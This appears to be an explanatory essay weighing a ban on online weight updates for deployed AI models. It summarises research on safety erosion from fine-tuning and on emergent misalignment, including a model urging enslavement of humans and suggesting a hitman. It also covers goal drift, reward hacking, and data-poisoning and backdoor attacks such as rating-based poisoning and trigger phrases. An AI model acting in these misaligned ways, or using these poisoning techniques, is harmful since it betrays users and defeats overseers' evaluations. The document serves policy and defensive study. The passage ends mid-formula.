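# Banning online weight updates as a way to control advanced AI

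## How a deployed model can learn, and what a ban would stop

Most AI models in public use do not learn from the people who use them. A company trains a model, stops changing it, tests it, and then serves the same model to everybody until a new version is ready. If a chatbot still applies a user's correction the next day, this is usually because the software around the model saved a note, while the model itself stayed the same. A ban on online weight updates would turn this industry practice into a rule, and what the rule would stop depends on what changes inside a model when it learns.

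### Weights and the step that changes them

Current AI models are built on neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another. *Teaching AI to learn*, an introduction in the magazine Transformer, explains that the weights start out random and that training adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its inputs. One estimate puts the number of weights in Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about a trillion.

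The adjustment is simple arithmetic, which a network with a single weight can illustrate. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a weight of 0.5, so an input of 2 gives an output of 1. In the training example, the correct output for that input is 3. The usual measure of error is the squared difference, here (1 − 3)² = 4.

Training then needs to know which way to move the weight. The gradient gives the answer: it is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. For this network it equals 2 × (output − target) × input, or 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that raising the weight lowers the error. The step itself follows one formula:

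new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that keeps the steps short. With a rate of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9. The same input now gives 1.8, and the error falls from 4 to 1.44. Another step brings the weight to 1.14 and the error to about 0.52.

Training a language model means doing this to all the weights at once, over and over, with an error that measures how little probability the model gave to the word that came next. Later stages of training use ratings of whole answers instead of the next word. The arithmetic is the same whether the example is a page of an old book or a complaint that a customer typed an hour ago, so a rule against online updates has to depend on the source of the data and on what happens between an update and the updated model reaching customers.

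During inference, the network uses its weights to compute an output from an input, and the weights don't change. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights that a developer saves at a chosen moment. The developer can test it, release it, or go back to it if a later one turns out badly.

### The release cycle and the online alternative

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the usual process with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. The developer trains CodeBot on existing code, freezes its weights, evaluates its abilities and safety, and deploys it. Programmers use the frozen model for months while the developer collects feedback and trains a second version on it. The developer then evaluates and deploys that version. Programmers' use of CodeBot therefore affects it only through a new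 version that the developer has tested and chosen to release.

Developers can now replace a frozen model much more often than once a year. Last Week in AI (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol a week apart in September 2026, although the time between launches is weak evidence of how long either model took to train or test.

In the online version of the story, CodeBot's weights change while programmers are using it. Whenever they accept a suggestion, reject one, or type a correction, that feedback contributes to a gradient step. Because the updates are continuous, there is never a distinct second version. By the sixth month, the programmers are working with weights that no evaluator has examined.

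### One correction, four levels

Changing its weights is only one way a deployed system can adapt. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, sorts systems by where the adaptation occurs. It starts from the frozen system and adds three levels of continual learning, labelled CL1 to CL3. To compare them, suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a function that fetches a web page. The assistant uses a popular public library, and the programmer replies that the team always uses its own in-house wrapper.

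1. Frozen. Each query reaches the model alone, so nothing carries over. The programmer asks for another function a minute later and gets the public library again. The correction may survive in the company's logs and come back months later in a new version, but Pacchiardi and colleagues leave new releases out of continual learning, along with one-off fine-tuning (extra training) that a user starts on purpose.

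2. Learning within a session (CL1). The software sends the conversation so far back to the model with every new question. The correction therefore sits in the context window, the text that the model can take into account when it produces an answer. The assistant uses the wrapper for the rest of the afternoon and has lost it by the next morning's session.

3. Learning through an external store (CL2). The assistant writes a line about the wrapper into a file or database, and the software puts that line into the context window in later sessions. It lasts until somebody deletes or overwrites it. The weights have not moved.

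4. Learning through parameters (CL3). The correction becomes a training example, and gradient steps shift the weights until the wrapper is the likelier choice. There is no line to read or delete. The change lasts until later training wears it away or the developer restores an earlier checkpoint. If all customers share one model, the shift reaches them too, including firms that have never heard of the wrapper.

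Real products mix these levels. For example, an ordinary chat assistant with a memory feature combines CL1 and CL2. CL3 covers slightly more than weight updates, because Pacchiardi and colleagues also count changes to the architecture of an agent (a system that acts through tools) as parameter learning.

They also describe the system's output as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z is the system's internal state, which includes earlier conversation, stored memories, weights and anything else that carries over. In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question always has the same distribution of answers, for every user and on every day. At the other three levels z changes with experience. A ban on online weight updates would hold only the weights constant and let the rest of z change, so it would not by itself stop AI systems from learning.

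One reason to single out the weights is that they are harder to repair. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The initiative doesn't mention the cruder remedy of restoring an old checkpoint. That works if the developer kept one and can tell when the trouble began, but it discards everything useful the model has learned since the checkpoint.

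### Catastrophic forgetting

Large models have stayed frozen mainly because training a network on new material alone tends to erase what it learned before, often suddenly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in toy networks more than 35 years ago. According to Transformer, it persists in modern language models, and some evidence suggests that it may be worse in larger ones.

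The network with one weight shows how this happens. Suppose its weight was 0.5 because it had earlier learned to answer 0.5 to an input of 1, with no error. After the two steps above, the weight is 1.14, so the network now answers 1.14 to that same input, though no example gave that answer. Both facts depended on the same weight, and only the new example determined how it changed. A network with billions of weights usually has room for both facts, but nothing in a gradient step on the new example preserves the old one.

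*Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues (2021) on a model trained on news from 1969 to 2017. The model did worse on articles from 2018 and 2019, which included names such as "Khashoggi" and words that appeared in no earlier document. The researchers then updated it on the newer articles as they arrived. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, fell by 10 per cent on the new years and rose by 5 per cent on the earlier ones. With every year counted equally, the updated model was worse than the original. Models at that time were small by today's standards, so the percentages are out of date, but developers still have to balance gains on new text against losses on old text.

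A developer can train on the new data only and accept the forgetting, or retrain from scratch on everything, which for some large models of 2021 would already have taken a single graphics processor more than 10,000 days. Both options are poor, so in practice developers compromise. They mix old material into the new data, or they leave the base model alone and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model to change its behaviour. An adapter takes up about as much storage as a short phone video, according to Transformer, and a developer can remove it later. It works well for small changes but badly for large new skills, and Verwimp and colleagues note that such methods don't identify which parts of the original knowledge need protecting.

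Some researchers think catastrophic forgetting is overrated as an obstacle. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has started a company called Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an episode of the investor Sequoia Capital's podcast, he calls forgetting "totally curable". Others are less sure. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that he thought it improbable that superintelligence would still not have transformed the world by 2036, but that if it hadn't, a failure to solve continual learning would be part of the most likely explanation. The disagreement matters to a regulator because a ban has almost no downside while forgetting keeps models frozen anyway,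 but could have a large one once forgetting is no longer an obstacle.

Frozen models are also cheaper to run. Baseten's *Powering Inference for the Continual Learning Era*, a vendor's account of serving models that keep changing, explains that nearly every technique for running a model cheaply assumes stable weights. For instance, servers reuse stored intermediate results, and small helper models predict the large model's next words in advance. When the weights change, the helper's predictions get worse. When every customer has different weights, the operator has to run thousands of models instead of a handful.

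### Where things stand in December 2026

The best-known assistants learn by storing memories. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that ChatGPT has a background process called "dreaming", which curates memories from past chats. OpenAI lets users read and correct the result. Anthropic gave the same name to a scheduled process in which its Claude agents review earlier sessions and their memory stores (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* presents memory and dreaming together as a system for "self-improving agents", and the improvement it describes takes place in stored memory.

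Neither company has publicly described a general assistant whose weights change as people talk to it. Forecasters disagree about how close this is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution within 2026. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that such learning was still some way off at the scale of the leading models. Products released so far have matched the slower forecast, but they are weak evidence of what the laboratories run internally.

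Some narrower products do update their models' weights from use, with coding tools furthest ahead. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes programming software, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and, after testing, releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

A start-up called Trajectory sells a similar service to other companies. It gathers records of how people use a customer's product, looks for failures, and trains adapters to fix them. Accounts differ on how often the models are updated. Baseten, which runs the resulting models, describes checkpoints that arrive hourly and reach live users about an hour after training ends. MediaPost reports that Trajectory's models train weekly, and that the goal is to update them every hour or at every interaction. Baseten has an interest in describing the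 fastest case, so weekly is the safer estimate of ordinary practice.

The line between testing an update and deploying it is also a little blurred. According to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*, a short company profile, updates pass the customer's own evaluations and approval process before they reach production. Baseten describes technical checks on each checkpoint, followed by a trial that splits live traffic between the old and new weights. The new weights are promoted only if the trial data support it, so some users are already talking to the updated model while it is still being tested.

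On 16 November 2026 the start-up Noeri announced that it had raised $110 million to build AI systems that improve over time (Wheatley, 2026, *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*). In *The plural of intelligence*, Noeri promises specialised AIs that "keep learning from real work" and lists upgraded "tools & models" among the results. These upgrades could be new weights, better prompts or a switch to a different model. Yejin Choi, who co-wrote Noeri's vision statement, had warned at Davos in January that safety tests may no longer hold for models that keep learning after deployment.

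Research is ahead of the products. Google has published designs in which part of a network rewrites its own weights as it reads. In November 2026 a team led by Jiajun Fan tried another approach, which Faisal (2026) summarised in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*. The team gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and to its graded answers on mathematics problems. The model found an internal direction that separated the answers it finished from the ones that ran out of space, and weakened that direction. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. The model changed its weights without any gradient steps, so a rule that defined an update as "training" would have missed the change.

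### The proposal

The ban comes to one sentence:

> A developer may not let data from the use of a deployed advanced AI model change its weights unless the changed model has first passed a separate evaluation and someone has decided to release it.

This wording has no single author. It draws on debates about whether a safety test is still valid after the model changes, about users who might corrupt a system that trains on what they type, and about companies that would tune a model ever more closely to each customer. People in those debates mostly ask for something milder than a ban. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists limits on how far a model may drift from its evaluated state, logs of what it learned, a separation between parts that may change and parts that may not, and continuous certification, but not a ban. The researcher Nathan Lambert comes closer. Transformer quotes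 him as writing that he would be happy with continual learning if companies had better incentives, but that as things are he would rather nobody offered it to the general public. He was worried about the feedback loop familiar from social media, and he was stating a preference without proposing a rule.

The sentence leaves most routes open for the programmer's correction. The correction can stay in the conversation, the assistant can write it into a project file, and the developer can train on it and ship the result in the next version. Only the direct route from the correction to live weights closes. Pacchiardi and colleagues supply the reason for closing it, though they don't draw that conclusion themselves. They write that evaluators would ideally test a learning system after every step of adaptation, but that this is infeasible where a system adapts often and separately for each user.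 The ban would make such testing compulsory for weight updates. A service that wanted to give each of a million customers a model with its own constantly changing weights would have to test a million models repeatedly, or do its learning in text.

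## What the ban is meant to prevent

The case for banning online weight updates rests on four premises. They come from separate debates, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. A safety evaluation describes one fixed model, and its results lapse once the model changes.
2. Ordinary learning, with no attacker involved, can wear away a model's safety training.
3. A model's goals may change after deployment, and a developer whose model keeps learning loses the last word on how it behaves.
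4. When people change a model by using it, it becomes hard to say who is responsible for what it does.

### Premise 1: evaluations expire

Evaluators test a model before release. If the model keeps learning from use, it soon differs from the one they tested, and their report no longer helps the public.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show how this could happen without an attack. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. It then learns from its users for six months. Some are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for good reasons, and CodeBot picks up knowledge of exploits from them that it lacked when evaluators tested it. The initiative calls this capability drift.

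Refusal erosion happens when updates reward a model for satisfying users. Suppose CodeBot refuses a request, and the user replies that they are a security professional who needs the code for a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system). Suppose also that most people who push back like this are telling the truth. The updates then teach CodeBot to treat pushback as a reason to comply, and after thousands of such exchanges it gives way more easily to everyone, including people who are lying.

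Frequent updates make it impractical to retest a model after each one, as Pacchiardi and colleagues warned. Stephanie Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a set of slides on the safety of changing models, adds that the difficulty depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new sets of weights a day. Frequent testing may also teach a model to pass the tests without becoming any safer, if the tests become part of what it learns from.

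Legal thresholds can become outdated in the same way. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both treat the computing power used in training as a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that this proxy gets worse if models gain abilities after release.

Evaluations of frozen models are already incomplete. Testers try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a model with fixed weights can still become more capable when somebody gives it better tools. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that continual learning would "further undermine" rules aimed at individual models, which implies that those rules already have gaps. These gaps limit what a ban could achieve, but developers can still build up knowledge about a frozen model. If a user finds a flaw in month four, the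 developer can reproduce it, work out who else it has affected since release, and check that a fix works. If the weights keep changing, earlier tests and findings become less useful.

The premise that updating a model's weights invalidates earlier evaluations is too strong in one respect, because a single small gradient step hardly changes a model. An evaluation loses its value gradually, at a rate that depends on what the model is learning. The CodeBot scenarios are thought experiments, so they don't show how fast this happens, but fine-tuning experiments show that a little training can be enough to make an evaluation unreliable.

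### Premise 2: ordinary learning can wear away safety training

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training changes the same weights that the models use for everything else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that no firewall separates "safety weights" from "capability weights". A gradient step on harmless material can therefore weaken a refusal, much as training a one-weight network on a new example can spoil its answer to an old one.

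In the best-known early test, from 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2024). A typical instruction is to name the three primary colours. The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass through a collection called Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama. Mixing 250 safety examples into GPT-3.5 Turbo's training reduced its share to 21.8 per cent. Using 1,000 gave 22.1 per cent, so adding more didn't help.

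Both models are obsolete, but newer models show the same effect. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer chat models, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of the versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on general instructions usually weakened refusals. Alpaca, a dataset of such instructions, did so in all 21 versions made by training adapters on it for the seven main models. School mathematics and medical exam questions usually had little effect on refusals, although the mathematics raised one model's harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the compliance rate by as much as 26 points. A developer therefore can't tell that an update is safe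 just by reading the training data.

Cao and colleagues also studied why refusals weakened. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate harmful from harmless requests. The same probes worked almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned versions, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. The models still represented the distinction internally, but it no longer led to refusal as reliably. This is a little more hopeful than if fine-tuning had overwritten the safety training, because restoring the link between the distinction and refusal may be easier than teaching the distinction again.

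Several rounds of training can make a model much less safe. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 examples for each. A combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6. The score stayed at 85.2 when they used a method that keeps updates away from the directions in the weights that matter most for safety, and retrains the model if it starts refusing fewer harmful requests. The protected model was nearly as skilled in the three fields as the unprotected one. Because the model was small and old, the result is better evidence that protection is possible than of how well it would work on a leading model.

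### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can make a model volunteer harmful answers, as well as comply with harmful requests. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an example that a group led by Jan Betley reported in February 2025. The group fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It asserted that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised someone who was fed up with their husband to consider a hitman. On a set of selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful in ways its developer never intended, compared with none of the original model's. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about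 50 per cent.

The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when they trained models on secure code, or when the user in each example had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. They suspect the model picks up on the intent the examples imply. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a safety test that counted only refusals could have passed them.

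Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. Only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs. They also note that the original rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley's group had fixed in advance, compared with 20 per cent on the selected questions. In their own runs, the misalignment appeared after the model had largely learned the task. Stopping training earlier avoided it in five of the seven affected runs while preserving at least 90 per cent of the task skill.

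Other researchers are less confident in early stopping. Betley and colleagues tracked a smaller model through training and doubted it would work. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends on seemingly minor features of the training data, and that differences in answer length had made it look much easier to reverse than it was. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested and cites evidence that measured rates shift when a different judge scores the same answers. A regulator can treat the effect as real in some large models, but should not rely on any particular percentage.

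Even if early stopping works perfectly, it would support the case for a ban, because someone has to save checkpoints, compare them and pick the last good one. A system that learns for as long as people use it has no final step at which to do this, unless a rule creates one.

### From fine-tuning to learning from use

All these experiments train a model on a prepared dataset, either once or in a few rounds. Chan reasonably treats fine-tuning as "weak continual learning", but the comparison can overstate or understate the effects of online weight updates.

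Experiments on emergent misalignment may exaggerate the danger of online updates because live data is more mixed than the data used in the experiments. Betley and colleagues cite work in which at least 75 per cent of the training examples had to be insecure code before emergent misalignment appeared, and a coding assistant's ordinary traffic is unlikely to contain that much. The company that runs online updates also controls the training, so it can add safety examples or discard a bad update. A customer who fine-tunes a model for a school or a shop may not know that anything has gone wrong.

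A model's refusals can weaken quickly. In a set of runs that ended with weakened refusals, Cao and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose by 22 points in total, 9 of them within the first 25 training steps, or 200 examples. A popular product could collect that many examples in minutes. Qi and colleagues found more damage with high learning rates and with small batches (the examples that the developer averages over in each step). Developers who want a system to learn fast from each user would be tempted to use both.

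Most of the fine-tuning studies also used a different kind of training. They taught models to imitate given answers, while learning from use would probably reward whatever users accept. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), which comes a little closer to learning from use, reports that models became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, even when the data contained nothing explicitly unsafe. It suggests a short round of safety training afterwards as a remedy. So there is good evidence that harmless-looking data can quickly weaken safety, but how quickly a real product would deteriorate under a competent developer is still a guess.

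Safety can also erode without weight updates, which is a more awkward problem for the ban. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that save their experiences in memory and reuse them. Attacks on these agents succeeded more often soon after the agents began to learn, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. In longer experiments, of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining. A ban on weight updates would not have covered any of these agents. Premise 2 is therefore a strong argument for controlling what a deployed system learns, but a weaker one for singling out its weights.

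### Premise 3: goals may change, and the developer loses the last word

Developers do their safety work near the end of training, and if the model is then frozen, nothing that happens in use can undo that work in the weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a 2026 sequence on the forum LessWrong, calls this the last-mover advantage. Developers lose it if the model keeps learning in use, because later updates could undo the safety work. Continual learning can also weaken other safeguards. For example, a model might learn dangerous material on the job that the developer had removed from its training data.

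The post describes three pathways by which a model's goals could change after deployment.

The first is that the developer loses control over how the model generalises. A developer can choose training tasks for the habits they teach, but an employer gives an AI agent whatever work needs doing. The post draws an analogy with staff who can become less honest about their time when a firm rewards billable hours, and with salespeople, who often get better at manipulation. Experimental support for this pathway includes emergent misalignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misbehaviour on other tests rose as models began to reward-hack. To try to prevent this, the researchers first trained some models on synthetic documents meant to break the link between cheating and bad behaviour, but those models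 started cheating sooner, nearly all of them within 10 to 15 steps. These were laboratory experiments, so they support the mechanism but don't show how often a real job would trigger it.

The second pathway is value systematization, Richard Ngo's term for the process by which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of something simpler and broader. His main example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mostly about total welfare. An AI agent might do something similar when its instructions to be helpful and to be harmless conflict and it has to decide which matters more. An agent that learns can keep any such conclusion and build on it. The support for this pathway is argument and analogy. According to the post, several other researchers disagree with its view on whether agents would reflect on their goals in this way, and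 the sequence's introduction, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, lists experiments on realistic goal shifts as work still to be done.

The third is memetic spread, in which one copy of a model passes goals or values to others. Adele Lopez has documented an indirect version, in which chatbot personas persuade users to post "seed prompts" that call up the same persona in other people's chats. Copies that share weight updates or a memory store wouldn't need human help to spread values. Alex Mallen argues that values which favour gaining influence would spread best, because a copy that holds them has a motive to pass them on. Mallen's post gives no example of a value spreading through shared weights, so the evidence for this pathway is indirect.

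Two of the three pathways could also run through stored text. According to the post, all of the risks are much worse when updates are unbounded and unreadable, which is more likely with weights. The post makes an exception for self-copying, which is easier for an agent whose learning is all in files because it doesn't have to steal any weights.

Online weight updates can also help developers correct mistakes. If an agent misbehaves in a situation that nobody foresaw, developers can retrain it quickly, and the post suggests that they could add a little character training (training aimed at a model's values and manner) every day. A ban would delay any correction based on data from use until the new version had passed its evaluation. Whether that delay does more harm than good depends on whether models retain good lessons as reliably as bad ones, which the post says is unclear.

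They also consider it "somewhat unlikely" that companies will offer agents with unbounded and unreadable updates to the public. They find it plausible that companies will instead keep such agents mostly internal and share them only with trusted partners. In that case, a rule about models in public service would miss most of the danger that premise 3 describes.

### Premise 4: responsibility blurs

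Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, gives an example from insurance. A developer takes effective precautions to stop its model discriminating by race, and a software company then retrains the model for the insurance business. An insurance agent uses the resulting product, which learns from that use until it discriminates illegally against clients, though the agent never intended it to.

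Each of the three has a defence. The insurance agent's use caused the change, but an insurance agent is badly placed to foresee or test for it. The software company knew the industry's risks and sold a product that could change, but the version it sold may have been fine. The developer understands models best, but its precautions worked on the model it released. A court would also have trouble establishing whether the bias came from the original training, the later learning or some interaction between them.

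Wilf-Townsend's broader point is that learning from use would give some control over AI models to people who know far less about them than AI companies do. At the moment, the companies that know most about the models also decide what goes into them, which makes them the natural target for regulation. Rules about a company's conduct would also be less effective, because important changes to a model would happen after the company had done its part.

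A ban would change the last step of the example. The agent's work could still produce training data, but somebody would have to test the updated model and decide to release it, and a court could ask who that was and what they checked. Wilf-Townsend expects that regulators may want to control how developers let their models change. A ban is the bluntest way to do that, though he doesn't call for one.

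Responsibility was already unclear before online learning, which is a problem for premise 4. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) imagine a customer who adapts a model for a school app and doesn't realise that the tuning has removed its safety measures. The model doesn't learn from use, and its weights can stay frozen after the tuning. They recommend telling customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning, which is a much milder remedy than a ban. The software company in the insurance example could also introduce the bias itself by deliberately retraining the model once. The ban as worded so far would allow this if the data didn't come from the product's use.

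A legislature could also address liability directly, for example by holding the seller responsible for whatever its product learns. The ban would have the narrower effect of requiring someone to make a recorded decision for every change to the weights based on use.

### The harms to reduce

A successful ban would have to make the following rarer or milder, without simply moving them into stored memory:

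- dangerous abilities that a model gains after its evaluation, like CodeBot's knowledge of exploits;
- weaker refusals than those of the checkpoint that the evaluators tested;
- broad misbehaviour that a model picks up from a narrow job, which a test of refusals may not detect;
- goals or habits that form in one setting and reach other users through shared weights;
- injuries caused by a change to the weights that nobody tested or decided to release;
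- any of these when someone brings them about on purpose, by poisoning the data that the system learns from.

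## Poisoning attacks on systems that keep training

Poisoning means planting data in what a system learns from, to teach it something the attacker wants. This can be a false fact, a bad habit or a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a name or an odd phrase. Backdoors are the hardest to find, because the model behaves normally in every test that leaves out the trigger.

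Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016, is the usual warning about systems that keep training. The proposed ban on online weight updates would still let a developer train on the same data a month later, so an attacker could poison the model without live updates. How much the ban would help depends on which attacks work only when the weights change during use.

### How one user can move a shared model

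When a developer trains a chatbot on its users' questions, ratings and accepted suggestions, each user chooses a few of the training examples, even though ordinary users can't edit the training data itself. To change the model for everyone, an attacker has to supply enough examples that push it in the same direction, and those examples have to look ordinary enough for the developer to keep.

A learner that tracks a single average shows what the timing of updates adds. For each value that arrives, it takes a small step:

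new estimate = old estimate + 0.01 × (new value − old estimate)

Suppose honest values average 0, and an attacker controls 5 per cent of the stream and always sends 10. The whole stream then averages 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If the estimate starts at 0, its expected value after n steps is 0.5 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is about 0.32 after 100 steps and 0.48 after 300, and approaches 0.5 as the steps continue.

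Now suppose the developer collects 10,000 values from the same stream and averages them in one batch. About 500 of them are poisoned, so the average is again 5,000 / 10,000, or 0.5. The poison has the same effect either way, but learning online removes the time for screening. A developer who holds the batch for a week can compare accounts, look for odd clusters and discard suspicious values. If that removes four in five of the poisoned values, the average falls to about 0.10. An online learner gets the same benefit only from checks that finish before each step. By the time a slower check finishes, users may already have spent a while with a model at 0.48.

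The comparison assumes that the poison arrives steadily. If 5 per cent of 300 values are poisoned, an attacker could instead send all 15 at the end. The online estimate then jumps to about 1.4, nearly three times the steady level, while the plain average of the same 300 values is still 0.5. Another 100 honest values bring the online estimate back to about 0.5. An attacker who controls timing therefore gains something from live updates.

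Continued training also helps defenders. If the attacker stops once the estimate has reached 0.5, the honest stream lowers it to about 0.18 within 100 steps. A frozen model that learned 0.5 from a poisoned batch stays at 0.5 until its developer replaces it.

### Attacks that work on ordinary periodic training

The attack closest to everyday use of a product requires only asking questions and rating answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who can't write the training answers because the model writes them. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false answer, then rates that answer highly. The researchers simulated the resulting records, mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones, and trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on all of them.

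Before training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions. After training, it chose the false claim in 51 per cent, or 65 per cent with a stronger version of the attack. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34 to about 81 per cent. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only overall quality would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

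The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. On the invented animal and the financial news, it went back to its original answers even after training on up to 5,000 examples, with up to 40 per cent of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16 per cent of the time. Insecure code was the exception. After the standard 200 examples, 60 per cent of the model's solutions to open-ended programming tasks contained the flaw the attacker had rewarded. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to overturn what it knows. That makes coding assistants a more plausible target than encyclopaedic facts. Coding assistants are also the products furthest ahead in learning from use.

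They also tried a second common training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and describe its effects as comparable, although the figures are much smaller, at about 11 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent in open answers. The 65 per cent figure is not an estimate of the rate for a commercial chatbot, whose developer may also discard hundreds of similar ratings from one account. The experiment does show that the attack needs no live updates, since all the training happened in one batch.

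A popular product may be vulnerable to poisoning even when honest users outnumber attackers. Hillel and colleagues found that with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still picked the fake news 73 per cent of the time.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested dilution on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents amount to 0.00016 per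 cent of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning a finished chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests that carried a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and the model still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

The running average can't explain this, because doubling the honest data would halve the poison's effect on it. A closer example is a learner that also keeps a second estimate, which it uses and updates only when the trigger is present. Honest data never contain the trigger, so they never pull this estimate back. After 250 poisoned values of 10, the second estimate is about 9.2, whether the learner has also received a thousand honest values or a billion. Real networks share weights between inputs with and without the trigger, so the separation is never this clean, but the example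 shows why measuring poison as a percentage of the data can mislead.

Planting a simple backdoor takes 250 documents, but getting one into a finished product is harder. In a related test, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive developers' pre-release safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

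#### Poison that looks harmless by itself

Developers can test a suspect batch of data by training a trial model on it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show how this test can fail. They told a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, which the original model had written for other users, the trained copy gave German answers to 72 per cent of the ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that mentioned other names.

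Clean data made the backdoor stronger by providing a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always appear together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. Tying the behaviour to the task takes a smaller change to the model, and nobody notices, because ordinary questions don't involve number lists. The clean lists show the same task without any sign of German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple regression formula for the fraction of the trait that comes through:

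L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n_c))

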